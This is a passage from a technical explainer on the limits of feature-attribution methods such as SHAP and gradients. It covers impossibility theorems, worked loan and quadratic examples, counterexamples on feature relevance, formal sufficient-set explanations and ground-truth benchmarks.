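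Even in the loan formula, SHAP gave her income −2 because she earns less than average, although each extra $10,000 adds 2 points to her score. If we know the model is linear, we can recover the slope by dividing the attribution by the distance from the average, −2 / (4 − 5) = +2. This fails on a curved model, where the slope at her income may differ from the slope elsewhere.

### Attributions as evidence in a test

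Bilodeau and colleagues treat the applicant's question as a hypothesis test, a choice between two statements about the model. The user picks a feature and a range, δ, on either side of its current value. For recourse, the null hypothesis could be that the output falls as income rises within this range, and the alternative that the output rises. They also consider spurious features, such as a watermark that an image classifier should ignore. For these, the null hypothesis is that the output stays constant as the feature changes within the range, and the alternative is that it varies.

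A test is any rule that turns the attribution into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. "Reject if the attribution is positive" is one such rule, but the user may choose any threshold, or a more complicated rule. Two numbers describe its quality:

- Specificity is the probability that the test keeps the null hypothesis when it is true.
- Sensitivity is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false.

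Both are guarantees, so each takes its lowest value over all the models in the class. A perfect test scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attribution and rejects the null hypothesis 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, and the two add up to 1 for any other percentage as well. The theorem is that every test based on a complete and linear method satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

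so none has a better guarantee than this kind of guessing.

The result requires the class of models to include piecewise linear functions, whose graphs consist of straight segments. Neural networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can represent these functions. The result also requires the baseline to sometimes put the feature outside the range the user is asking about.

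### Why the test fails

When a model's output is the sum of a curve for income and a function of the other features, linearity makes income's attribution depend only on the income curve. Completeness then fixes the attribution as the curve's height at the applicant's income minus its average height over the baseline. But the applicant wants to know the curve's slope around her income, which this difference doesn't determine because the curve can bend anywhere between her income and the baseline.

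Suppose half of the baseline applicants earn $20,000 and half earn $70,000. Each of the five models below gives a score of 3 at $40,000, and its score changes linearly between the incomes shown.

| Model | Output at $20,000 | From $35,000 to $45,000 | Output at $70,000 | Attribution of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | rises from 2.5 to 3.5 | 10 | −2 |
| B | 0 | falls from 3.5 to 2.5 | 10 | −2 |
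| C | 0 | stays at 3 | 10 | −2 |
| D | 0 | rises from 2.5 to 3.5 | −4 | +5 |
| E | 0 | rises from 2.5 to 3.5 | 6 | 0 |

For model A the attribution is 3 − (0 + 10)/2 = −2. Models B and C have the same outputs as A at the two baseline incomes, so their attributions are also −2. But a raise to $45,000 would help the applicant under A, hurt her under B and do nothing under C.

A test that uses only the −2 must treat A and B alike. If it returns "rises" with probability q, it is right about A with probability q and about B with probability 1 − q. Its guaranteed sensitivity is therefore at most q and its guaranteed specificity at most 1 − q, so their sum is at most 1. Comparing A with C gives the same result for spurious features. Adding the other features' attributions wouldn't help, because in these models they depend only on those features' curves.

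The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour inside the range and any attribution, we can adjust the outputs at baseline values outside the range until the average gives that attribution. Models D and E, for example, both behave exactly like A near the applicant, but D's attribution is +5 and E's is 0. A user who takes a score of zero to mean that the model ignores income would be wrong about E.

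Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP give identical scores for all five models, so their agreement is no evidence that either answers the question. The theorem does not cover conditional SHAP, which is not linear in the required sense. But when the features are independent of each other, conditional SHAP is the same as marginal SHAP and has the same problem.

### A family of smooth models

The models in the table have kinks in convenient places, but smooth and very simple models can mislead in the same way. Take a single feature x and the formula

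f(x) = ax² − x

where a is a number that training would set. We explain the output at x = 1. The baseline consists of two equally likely points, +√0.75 and −√0.75, which average zero and whose square is 0.75. The output at x = 1 is a − 1, and the average output over the baseline is 0.75a, so

attribution = (a − 1) − 0.75a = 0.25a − 1

slope at x = 1: 2a − 1

For a = 1, the attribution is −0.75 and the slope is +1. A user who took the negative attribution to mean that raising x lowers the output would be wrong. The attribution is negative when a is below 4 and the slope is positive when a is above 0.5, so they have opposite signs for every a between 0.5 and 4. If a follows a standard normal distribution, this happens in about 31% of models.

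Always answering "falls" without looking at the attribution would also be right 69% of the time, because a is below 0.5 in 69% of models. The attribution's sign adds almost nothing, since it is positive only when a exceeds 4, which happens about 3 times in 100,000.

A well-informed user can, however, work out the slope from the size of the attribution. If they know the baseline and that the model has the form ax² − x, they can calculate that a = 4 × (attribution + 1), so the slope is 8 × attribution + 7. An attribution of −0.75 then gives the correct slope of +1. The theorem doesn't apply to this user, because a family of models with one adjustable number is far from rich. Users of neural networks rarely know anything so specific about the model's function.

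### What happened on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the problem arises in models not designed to cause it. They repeatedly trained a neural network to high accuracy on real data, computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores for various features, and compared the scores with how the networks actually behaved. The recourse task was to tell whether the output increased or decreased with the feature, and the spurious-feature task was to tell whether the output changed with the feature at all.

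They plotted the sensitivity and specificity that different tests achieved with each method. For recourse on a tabular dataset of wine quality, the results for SHAP and Integrated Gradients lay near the diagonal line that represents random guessing. So did the results for spurious features on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Accuracy was sometimes above 50%, but only because one answer was more common than the other, as in the quadratic example, and it was still no better than guessing.

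These experiments measure how well the tests did on real networks, while the theorem assumes the least favourable model, so the experiments are better evidence about practice. They cover only one use of the scores, judging a network's local behaviour from a feature's attribution. They don't cover other uses, such as when a developer uses SHAP to notice that a patient's ID number has leaked into the data.

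### Why the plain gradient does better, up to a point

The gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. In the table it gives +1 for model A, −1 for B and 0 for C, all correct. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient passes their test if the changes are small enough. This follows almost directly from the definition of a slope, because a positive slope at a point means that the output rises for a sufficiently small increase in the feature.

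How small depends on the model. With a = 1, the quadratic has a slope of 2x − 1, which is +1 at x = 1 and stays positive as far down as x = 0.5. Compare

g(x) = −x + 0.01 × sin(200(x − 1))

This function also has a slope of +1 at x = 1, but it stays within 0.01 of the line −x. The slope turns negative once x increases by about 0.005, and raising x from 1 to 2 lowers the output by about 1. So the gradient is accurate for both functions, but we can't use it to predict how the second responds to any realistic change in x.

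The two functions differ in how fast their slopes can change. If the slope changes by at most β for each unit of x, a positive slope s stays positive for a distance of at least s/β. This guaranteed distance is ½ for the quadratic, where β is 2, but only 0.0025 for the function with the ripple, where β is 400.

A trained network's gradient can change sharply between nearby inputs. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps where two pieces meet. Sarpong and Commey summarise work by Ghorbani, Dombrowski and others, who constructed tiny changes to typical inputs that left the prediction nearly the same but substantially altered gradient-based attributions. A gradient that changes this easily is a poor guide to how the model reacts to even modest changes in a feature.

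### What does an explanation rule out?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask a broader question than the ones above about a single feature. They ask whether an explanation lets its recipient conclude anything about the model's other predictions. Their framework is for tabular data and covers gradients, marginal SHAP and two kinds of explanation that are not feature attributions.

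It starts from the user's background knowledge, which they represent as a class of functions F that the model could be. Seeing the output at the input x₀ narrows this down to F_predict, the functions in F that give that output. Seeing the explanation narrows it further to F_explain, the functions that would also produce the same explanation. One could call an explanation useful as soon as it excludes a single function, but Günther and colleagues ask for more. They draw a random sample S of n inputs and compare the lists of outputs that the two sets of functions can produce on it. The explanation is informative if there is a positive probability that F_explain can produce fewer such lists:

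Pr( F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ) > 0

Suppose the applicant knows that the bank's model is linear. Infinitely many linear formulas could give her score of 3. If she also learns the gradient, +2 and −3, she can work out that the constant is 3 − 8 + 6 = 1. She then knows the whole formula, so the explanation is as informative as it could be.

Now suppose the model is a decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of threshold questions and gives everyone in the same group the same output. The gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that it is zero at $40,000 rules out trees with a threshold at exactly that value, but she learns nothing about any other applicant's score, because a tree with a threshold at $40,001 instead would give nearly the same outputs.

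In most of their results, an explanation fails for a flexible class and succeeds for a restricted one. An anchor in the table is a rule such as "income above $30,000 and debt below $20,000", together with the share of matching inputs that receive the same decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable functions, even with bounded slopes; all polynomials | functions whose slopes are bounded and change at a bounded rate; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
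| Marginal SHAP | decision trees of any depth; GAMs built from such trees | decision trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | decision trees of any depth | decision trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | decision trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions | trees up to a fixed depth; functions that change at a bounded rate, if the user also learns the score at the counterfactual |
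| Nearest counterfactual | | trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

The gradient results explain why the earlier success was limited. The gradient constrains the model's outputs near the input when there is a bound on how fast the slope changes. A bound on the slope itself is not enough, because the slope could still switch from +1 to −1 right beside the input.

SHAP uses a much larger part of the input space, so its failure is more surprising. The scores at x₀ depend on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with x₀. A tree of unlimited depth can put any finite number of other applicants into separate tiny boxes and give each box any output without changing the SHAP scores at x₀. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight groups, so it cannot do this for a large sample.

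Attributions can fail to show how a model reacts to a change in a feature even when the model is a GAM. Marginal SHAP recovers exactly what each feature contributes to a GAM's prediction, which is the height of the feature's curve minus the curve's average height. But if the curve can jump at any point, we can't infer anything about its height at $45,000 from its height at $40,000.

The nearest counterfactual, which is the closest input to x₀ with a different decision, is informative for all three flexible classes because every input closer to x₀ must receive the same decision as x₀. In practice, programs search for counterfactuals with heuristics that cannot guarantee finding the nearest one, so inputs closer than the one they find may still receive a different decision.

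The definition of informativeness excludes some true information about the model. In the loan model, SHAP's scores of −2 and −3 must add up to the applicant's score of 3 minus the average output, so the average is 8. The definition doesn't count this information because an average puts no limit on any finite list of predictions. Yet an explanation that restricts the outputs only in a tiny region around the input counts as informative. Günther and colleagues therefore describe informativeness as a necessary criterion but "by no means sufficient".

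### Do more explanations help?

The essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* points out that plotting SHAP values against feature values across a dataset reproduces the line of a linear model or the curves of a GAM. An analyst can then read the slope from the plot, even though no single SHAP value reveals it.

Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, provided they don't overlap). A sufficiently flexible model can match every point in the plot and behave differently between them. This standard is strict, though, because it requires the user to exclude possibilities with certainty. Scientists routinely draw a curve through measured points without being certain what happens between them, and a hundred SHAP values along a smooth line are reasonable evidence that the model is smooth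 there. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold only with high probability to future work.

Analysts who average each feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard the features with low averages can discard a feature that the model depends on. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example of a two-feature model whose data lie on a ring. The first feature's marginal SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring, even though the model's output there depends on that feature. This is possible because marginal SHAP combines the first feature of one case with the second feature of another. Many of these combinations lie off the ring, where the model's outputs can cancel the feature's effect on the ring.

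They propose shuffling each column of the data independently before computing the SHAP values, so that the average also covers the off-ring combinations. They prove that if a feature's values are zero over all such combinations, the model doesn't depend on that feature, and that if their average is small, removing the feature has little impact. The guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, the usual program for approximating SHAP values. An analyst can use it to identify features the model doesn't need, but the applicant still doesn't learn whether her score would rise or fall.

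### Are the worst cases realistic?

One objection to these proofs is that they allow the model to be any function in a huge class, whereas training doesn't choose functions at random or select for ones on which SHAP fails. The essay on imperfect methods argues that a method can fail in some cases and still be worth using. Its author has found that different interpretation methods usually give a coherent picture of a model, but admits that this evidence is anecdotal and that a proper answer would need a representative sample of real applications.

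There is mathematical support for part of this objection. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider smooth models and methods that are complete and linear, give unused features zero, and respond in proportion to small changes in the model. They prove that for any such method

attribution = slope × (input − baseline) + remainder

for each feature, where the size of the remainder is at most L × d × M / 2. Here M is the largest curvature of the model, d is the number of features, and L measures how strongly the method reacts to changes in the model. If the model is nearly linear, the remainder is small, and a user can recover the slope by dividing by the distance from the baseline, as in the loan example.

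For the quadratic formula with a baseline of zero, the attribution at x = 1 is a − 1, the slope is 2a − 1 and the remainder is −a. The attribution of −0.9 is close to the slope of −0.8 when a = 0.1, but at a = 0.8 the two have opposite signs, with an attribution of −0.2 and a slope of +0.6. The bound also grows with the number of features, so it guarantees little for an image with thousands of pixels unless the curvature is tiny. A ReLU network has kinks, and a smooth copy of it must have very high curvature there.

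The objection is correct that the theorem alone doesn't establish how often attributions mislead people. But attributions can fail even on simple models, such as a quadratic or a curve of three straight segments. The experiments on trained networks are also evidence against the idea that training avoids the problem. Agreement between methods is weak evidence in defence of attributions, since SHAP and Integrated Gradients agreed on all five loan models without answering the applicant's question.

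Anyone making this defence also has to explain how a user would know that a model is simple enough. In a statistics blog post, *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it*, Jessica (2023) recounts a talk by Ulrike von Luxburg, a co-author of both the ring example and the work on informativeness. Von Luxburg argued that guarantees exist for simple models, where people hardly need explanations, but become useless for the complex models where people do need them. One can extend SHAP with scores for combinations of features, and the extended scores describe the model faithfully once they include its largest interaction. But 20 features have more than a million possible combinations, and a list that long explains very little.

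A model can be complicated overall and still change slowly, so that conclusion is slightly too pessimistic. A network with thousands of parameters may have a known limit on how fast its slope changes, in which case the gradient is informative. Most attributions come without this kind of information, but Günther and colleagues recommend giving it to users along with the explanation.

### Asking the model directly

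Anyone who can compute SHAP values can also run the model on altered inputs, since that is how marginal SHAP works. For a specific question, it is often better to run the model directly. To find out whether a raise to $45,000 would increase the applicant's score, the bank can enter $45,000 and compare the new score with the current one. Model A returns 3.5, B returns 2.5 and C returns 3. Two evaluations, one at each income, give an exact answer for any model, however irregular.

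Questions about a whole range take more evaluations. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test for spurious features that evaluates the model n times within the range and reports that the model uses the feature if any output differs. Its specificity is 1, because a flat model never produces a difference. Its sensitivity approaches 1 as n grows, if the output changes no faster than a known rate L.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose that somewhere in the range the output differs from the applicant's score by at least ε. Because it can only change at rate L, it must differ from her score over a stretch of at least ε/L. The whole range has length 2δ, so a randomly chosen income falls in that stretch with a probability of at least ε/(2Lδ), and

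sensitivity ≥ 1 − (1 − ε/(2Lδ))ⁿ

Suppose the range is $5,000 on either side, so δ = 0.5, and the output changes by at most 2 points per $10,000. If the difference is at least 0.2 points, each evaluation has at least a 10% chance of finding it. Twenty evaluations then give a sensitivity of at least 88%, and fifty give more than 99%.

Querying a model at selected values can miss a narrow spike between them if there is no bound on the model's rate of change. The number of evaluations also grows quickly when several features change together; testing every combination of ten values for each of five features takes 100,000. The user must also decide beforehand which change matters, whereas an attribution method scores every feature without that decision. Bilodeau and colleagues regard having to decide as an advantage because they think understanding a model is not a well-defined goal until someone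 specifies a concrete task.

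## Do attributions separate the features a decision depends on from the rest?

A refused applicant may also want to know which entries on her form the refusal depended on. People often answer this with a ranked list of attributions, examining the features at the top and ignoring those at zero. This is justified only if the features at zero are exactly those that play no part in the decision. Logic-based explainability, a branch of XAI that proves statements about models, defines "playing a part" precisely.

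### Sufficient sets and relevant features

Let v be the input to explain. A set S of features is sufficient if fixing those features at their values in v also fixes the prediction, whatever values the other features take:

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

If the output is a number, the definition can allow a small difference, |f(x) − f(v)| ≤ δ. The set of all features is always sufficient, so the interesting sets are the minimal ones, which stop being sufficient if we remove any feature. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

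Suppose a bank approves anyone with a steady income who also has collateral or is already a customer. It refuses an existing customer who has no steady income and no collateral. Her lack of a steady income is enough for a refusal, and no set of features that leaves out income is enough. Income is therefore relevant, while collateral and customer status are irrelevant.

Irrelevant features are also never part of the smallest set of changes that alters a prediction, as Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) show in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. In the example, a steady income alone would get the customer her loan.

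An attribution method separates relevant from irrelevant features if it gives every irrelevant feature a score of zero and every relevant one a non-zero score. SHAP does not always do this. If all eight combinations of the bank's three yes/no features are equally likely, SHAP gives the customer's income −0.417, her lack of collateral −0.042 and her customer status +0.083, although the last two are irrelevant to the decision. The same function, without the loan example, appears in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), by Huang and Marques-Silva.

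### A decisive feature with a score of zero

Income gets the largest score in that example, but in the following model, where each feature has two equally likely values, the relevant feature gets a score of zero.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

We explain the last row, (1, 1). When feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever feature 2 is. If only feature 2 is fixed, the output can still be 1 or 2. Feature 1 alone is therefore the only minimal sufficient set, and feature 2 is irrelevant.

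SHAP needs the average output for each set of known features:

- With nothing known, it is (−2 + 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5.
- With feature 1 known, it is (1 + 1)/2 = 1.
- With feature 2 known, it is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5.
- With both known, it is 1.

Each attribution averages the change over the two possible orders:

φ₁ = ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1.5) = 0

φ₂ = ½ × (1.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5

Feature 1 raises the average when it comes first and lowers it by the same amount when it comes second, so its two contributions cancel. Feature 2 gets the whole difference of 0.5 between the output and the average. All of that credit comes from the order in which feature 2 comes first, while feature 1 is still unknown. It therefore depends on rows where feature 1 is 0, even though feature 1 is 1 in the input. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a regression tree with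 the same structure and slightly different numbers.

These are exact Shapley values, so more samples would only bring an estimate closer to 0 and 0.5. Marginal and conditional SHAP give the same values here because the two features are independent. A LIME fit that weights all four rows equally does no better, giving feature 1 a coefficient of 1 and feature 2 a coefficient of 2.

Estimation error is another problem. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva compared the standard SHAP program with exact values on 3,200 inputs. The program ranked the features in the correct order for only 3.5% of the inputs.

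### How often does this happen?

The same paper contains the first counterexamples. In one, the function's output equals feature 2 when feature 1 is 1, and feature 3 when feature 1 is 0. At the input (1, 0, 1), feature 3 is irrelevant but gets an attribution of ⅛. At (1, 1, 1), all three features are relevant, but feature 1 gets zero.

Huang and Marques-Silva then checked all 65,536 functions of four yes/no features at all 16 inputs.

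| Failure | Functions with at least one such input |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.90% |
| A relevant feature gets zero and an irrelevant one doesn't | 3.96% |

These percentages count a function even if it fails at only one of its 16 inputs. Failures are rarer when counted by input. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in about 10% of the roughly one million function-input pairs, and the combination in the four-row example occurs in at most 0.5%. Most of these functions also look nothing like a model someone would train.

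Six decision trees trained on public datasets are more realistic, though each has only six to ten yes/no features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 3% to 59% of inputs, depending on the dataset, and for more than half of the inputs in three datasets. No relevant feature got a score of exactly zero in any of the six trees. In practice, a wrong ranking therefore seems more likely than a relevant feature scoring zero.

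Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the failures don't disappear as the number of features grows, using constructions like the bank's two rules. One combines a strict rule with a lenient one that approves everyone the strict rule does and some others. Each rule can use any number of features, and an added feature selects which rule applies. If an applicant is judged by the lenient rule and fails it, the added feature is irrelevant, because the strict rule would reject them too. But being judged by the lenient rule raises the average approval rate, so the feature's Shapley value is positive. In another construction, an irrelevant feature gets the largest score.

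The failure can occur without yes/no features or sudden jumps in the output. In 2024 the group extended the counterexamples to regression models, including Lipschitz-continuous ones, whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, review these results and report that the failure also affects differentiable models.

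A polynomial is enough to confirm this. Let both features be uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, and let

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 + (x₁ − 1)² × (1.5 − 9(x₂ − 1)²)

At (1, 1) the output is 1, and it stays 1 for every x₂ if x₁ is 1. The average output is again 0.5 with neither feature known, 1 with only x₁ known, 1.5 with only x₂ known and 1 with both known. SHAP therefore assigns 0 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂, as before.

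### Replacing the average with a test of sufficiency

Létoffé and colleagues trace the failure to the function v(S) that the Shapley formula averages, not to the formula itself. They replace SHAP's expected output with a yes/no test:

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient, and 0 otherwise

In the four-row model, v is 1 for every set that contains feature 1 and is 0 for every other set. Feature 1 therefore gets ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, and feature 2 gets 0. These corrected scores are provably zero for all irrelevant features and no others.

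The corrected scores can also rank the relevant features. In an example by Huang and Marques-Silva, a prediction has four features and two minimal sufficient sets, {1, 2} and {2, 4}.

| Feature | Relevant? | SHAP | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | −0.125 | 1/6 |
| 2 | yes | −0.333 | 2/3 |
| 3 | no | +0.083 | 0 |
| 4 | yes | 0 | 1/6 |

Feature 2 gets most of the credit because every sufficient set contains it, while features 1 and 4 can replace each other. Political scientists use the same calculation, the Shapley–Shubik index, to measure voters' power to turn a losing coalition into a winning one.

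The repair discards information that SHAP provides. Corrected scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature counted for or against the applicant. They always add up to 1, whatever the output, so they are not complete in the sense used for SHAP. They are better described as a different measure than as more accurate SHAP scores.

Létoffé and colleagues also tried a milder change that works with the existing SHAP program, defining v(S) as the share of inputs matching S that receive the same prediction. Standard SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 possible inputs to six small decision trees, while the modified version never did. But the modified version doesn't guarantee this ranking in general. For a yes/no model it produces the original SHAP scores, apart from a possible change of sign, so the refused customer's status would still get a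 non-zero score.

For larger models, the group's program nuSHAP estimates the corrected scores by sampling orders of the features. If it can't test sufficiency on the model itself, it tests a sample of inputs, and counts a set of features as sufficient if every sampled input with the same values for those features gets the same prediction. Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's feature rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and emphasises the top few features. Average overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, at most 0.2 on several others, and zero on images of handwritten digits. On the digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds per image and SHAP took 281.

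The low overlap shows that the two programs measure different things, but not that nuSHAP has found the relevant features. A few pixels in one image may have a combination of values that no other image in the sample shares. Those pixels then pass the test automatically, even if the model would give a different prediction for an image outside the sample with the same combination.

### Average contribution is not relevance

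None of these counterexamples violates the Shapley axioms. The zero-score axiom applies only to features that never change the output, and feature 2 in the four-row model does change it when feature 1 is 0. The scores correctly describe average contributions. The refused customer's status gets +0.083 because being a customer improves an average applicant's chances. "Refused despite being a customer" is a reasonable summary of her case, and the corrected scores can't express it.

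This is a good defence of SHAP as a measure of average contribution, but not of the way people commonly read it. Huang and Marques-Silva quote earlier work on Shapley explanations, in which a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. A reader will easily take "the prediction" to mean the one being explained, and will also assume the converse, that a zero means no influence. In the four-row model, such a reader would discard the one feature that fixes the output. The zero is a correct average of +0.5 and −0.5, but the reader can't tell this from the score alone.

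Relevance also has weaknesses, because it doesn't account for how likely an input is. For example, suppose a model has 21 yes/no features and its output equals feature 1, except that it flips when the other twenty are all 0. At an input of all ones, every feature is relevant, although the other twenty change the output for only about one in a million of their combinations. The corrected scores reduce this problem by giving feature 1 a score of 20/21 and each of the others 1/420, but they still don't depend on how often the exception occurs.

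In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) acknowledge the common criticism that sufficient sets are too rigid and can become too large to be informative. Many researchers now use a probabilistic version, which requires only that the prediction stay the same with a high enough probability, such as 95% or more. Huang also co-authored the counterexamples to SHAP.

So anyone who uses attributions to decide which features a prediction didn't depend on needs the property, but someone who wants to know what helped or hurt an applicant compared with the average doesn't. Létoffé and colleagues contend that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. That is fair where a publication treated a low score as proof that the prediction didn't depend on a feature, but the counterexamples don't undermine every use of the scores.

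### What it costs to find the relevant features

Changing one feature at a time can miss relevant ones. Suppose a bank approves anyone with a steady income or collateral, and an applicant has both. Removing either one leaves her approved, yet each is sufficient by itself, so both are relevant. A general test has to check combinations of features and, for each combination, all the values the remaining features could take.

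Deciding whether a feature is relevant is extremely hard in general. Huang and Marques-Silva cite a proof that the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. For decision trees, it can be solved in polynomial time. For logical circuits called d-DNNFs, exact SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time, but deciding relevance is NP-complete. A method that gave zero to exactly the irrelevant features would decide relevance, so unless P = NP, no such method can run in polynomial time on all d-DNNFs. Létoffé and colleagues confirm that computing their corrected scores exactly is NP-hard for d-DNNFs.

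Finding one minimal sufficient set is easier than finding all the relevant features. A program can start with every feature fixed, free them one at a time, and fix a feature again if freeing it would allow the prediction to change. For a neural network, each step requires a verifier, a program that checks whether any allowed input changes the prediction, and this check is NP-hard. The result depends on the order in which the program tries to free the features. For the applicant with both income and collateral, it returns whichever it tries to free last, so a feature outside the set may still be relevant.

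*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) speeds this up by freeing many features at once. Its program calculates an upper limit on how much each pixel could reduce the predicted class's lead over the others. If the lead is 5 and each of three pixels could reduce it by at most 2, the program can safely free any two together, but not all three. The program produced the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10.

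The guarantee covers only changes that keep the image within a small, fixed distance of the original, so a freed pixel could still matter if it changed more. The limits are also conservative, so the program may keep pixels that it could have freed. Boumazouza and colleagues estimate how many by searching for counterexamples and, if needed, running a slower, more exact program.

Another approach is to use a model that is easier to verify. A neural additive model is a GAM in which a small neural network computes each curve. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) find the smallest sufficient set for such a model, again for changes within a fixed distance. They calculate how far each feature could reduce the model's lead, then free the features with the smallest reductions first. With a lead of 5 and possible reductions of 1, 1.5, 2 and 4, they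 can free the first three features and keep only the last. After their program calculates and sorts the reductions, the number of verifier runs it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. For a general network, finding the smallest set can take exponentially many runs.

This method depends on the features contributing separately. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient set becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again if the model also contains terms that combine features, even if each term combines only a small, fixed number of features. They give one efficient method for models whose combinations overlap very little, and another that uses a stricter definition of sufficiency, in which a free feature may take different values in different terms at the same time. Sets that pass this stricter test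 are always sufficient, but may be larger than necessary. On nine benchmarks, the two methods found much smaller sets than freeing features one at a time, and often ran faster.

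## Do the failures appear in trained networks?

Most of the counterexamples so far are small constructed functions, and networks trained on photographs or text might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks, but only on how the output responds to a change in a feature. It is harder to test whether attributions pick out features that carry information about the target, because with ordinary data nobody knows which features those are. Researchers therefore build ground-truth benchmarks, datasets in which they place the information themselves.

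### Building and scoring a benchmark

The builder chooses a pattern for each class, combines it with a background unrelated to the class, and records which pixels the pattern covers. A network that learns to tell the classes apart accurately must be using at least some of the recorded pixels, so a method with the SAP should give its high scores only to those pixels.

Three scores measure how well it does, usually after removing the attributions' signs. If the pattern covers k pixels, precision is the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that lie in the pattern. Importance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls there. The earth mover's distance also takes into account how far away the misplaced attribution is. It treats attributions as heaps of earth and finds the cheapest way to spread them evenly over the pattern, where moving a heap costs its size times the distance.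 Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, turn this cost into a score that is 1 for a perfect match:

EMD score = 1 − lowest total cost / greatest distance between two pixels

For example, take a row of five pixels in which the pattern covers the first two.

| Attributions | Precision | Mass accuracy | EMD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
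| 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

In the first row, half the attribution has to move one pixel, for a total of 0.5, and the greatest distance is 4. In the second row, it has to move three pixels. The third row has no false positives but still loses a tenth of a point because its attribution is uneven. This penalty can be unfair, since a network may rely mainly on one of the two pixels, which is partly why Clark and colleagues added mass accuracy.

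### From blobs to bird photographs

Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested the SAP by training linear classifiers on 100 datasets of 8 × 8 pixel images. A signal that differed between the classes appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. The upper right was therefore a suppressor, because a classifier could use it to cancel the distractor in the upper left. They measured how often a randomly chosen informative pixel outranked a randomly chosen uninformative one, which would be 0.5 by guessing. Even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, LIME and permutation importance stayed near 0.6, while SHAP and LRP did moderately well. The Pattern approach and FIRM, which gave the suppressor zero in the two-feature problem, came close to 1.

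Clark and colleagues extended the test to neural networks. Their 64 × 64 pixel images contain T- or L-shaped tetrominoes, which are shapes made of four squares. In the simplest task, each class has one shape in a fixed place. In others, the shape multiplies the background instead of adding to it, or appears at a random position and angle. In the fourth task, an "exclusive or", both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match in brightness.

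The background is white noise, where every pixel varies independently; smoothed noise, where neighbouring pixels vary together; or a photograph. Smoothing turns pixels near a shape into suppressors, because they carry information about the noise that covers the shape. Clark and colleagues applied sixteen attribution methods to linear classifiers, fully connected networks and convolutional networks, all at least about 80% accurate. They compared these methods with four control maps that don't depend on the model: random numbers, the image itself and the outputs of two edge detectors, which mark sharp changes in brightness.

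The attribution methods mostly did worse on smoothed noise than on white noise, as suppressor theory predicts. On smoothed noise, one of the edge detectors, the Laplace filter, also beat nearly all of them in the random-position and "exclusive or" tasks. Smoothed noise has few sharp edges, which probably helped the filter. But attribution methods can use the trained network as well as the image, so they should be able to do better. No method was best throughout. Two networks with similar accuracy on the same task could also produce very different explanations.

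Some of these results should be read with caution. Clark and colleagues point out that the networks could learn the random-position task only when the shapes stood out strongly, unlike in most real images. The "exclusive or" task also doesn't test the SAP, which would require a score of zero for every pixel, as it did for both coins in the earlier example. The benchmark instead counts the shapes as informative because it also accepts features that determine the class by construction, which is a more sensible standard than the SAP.

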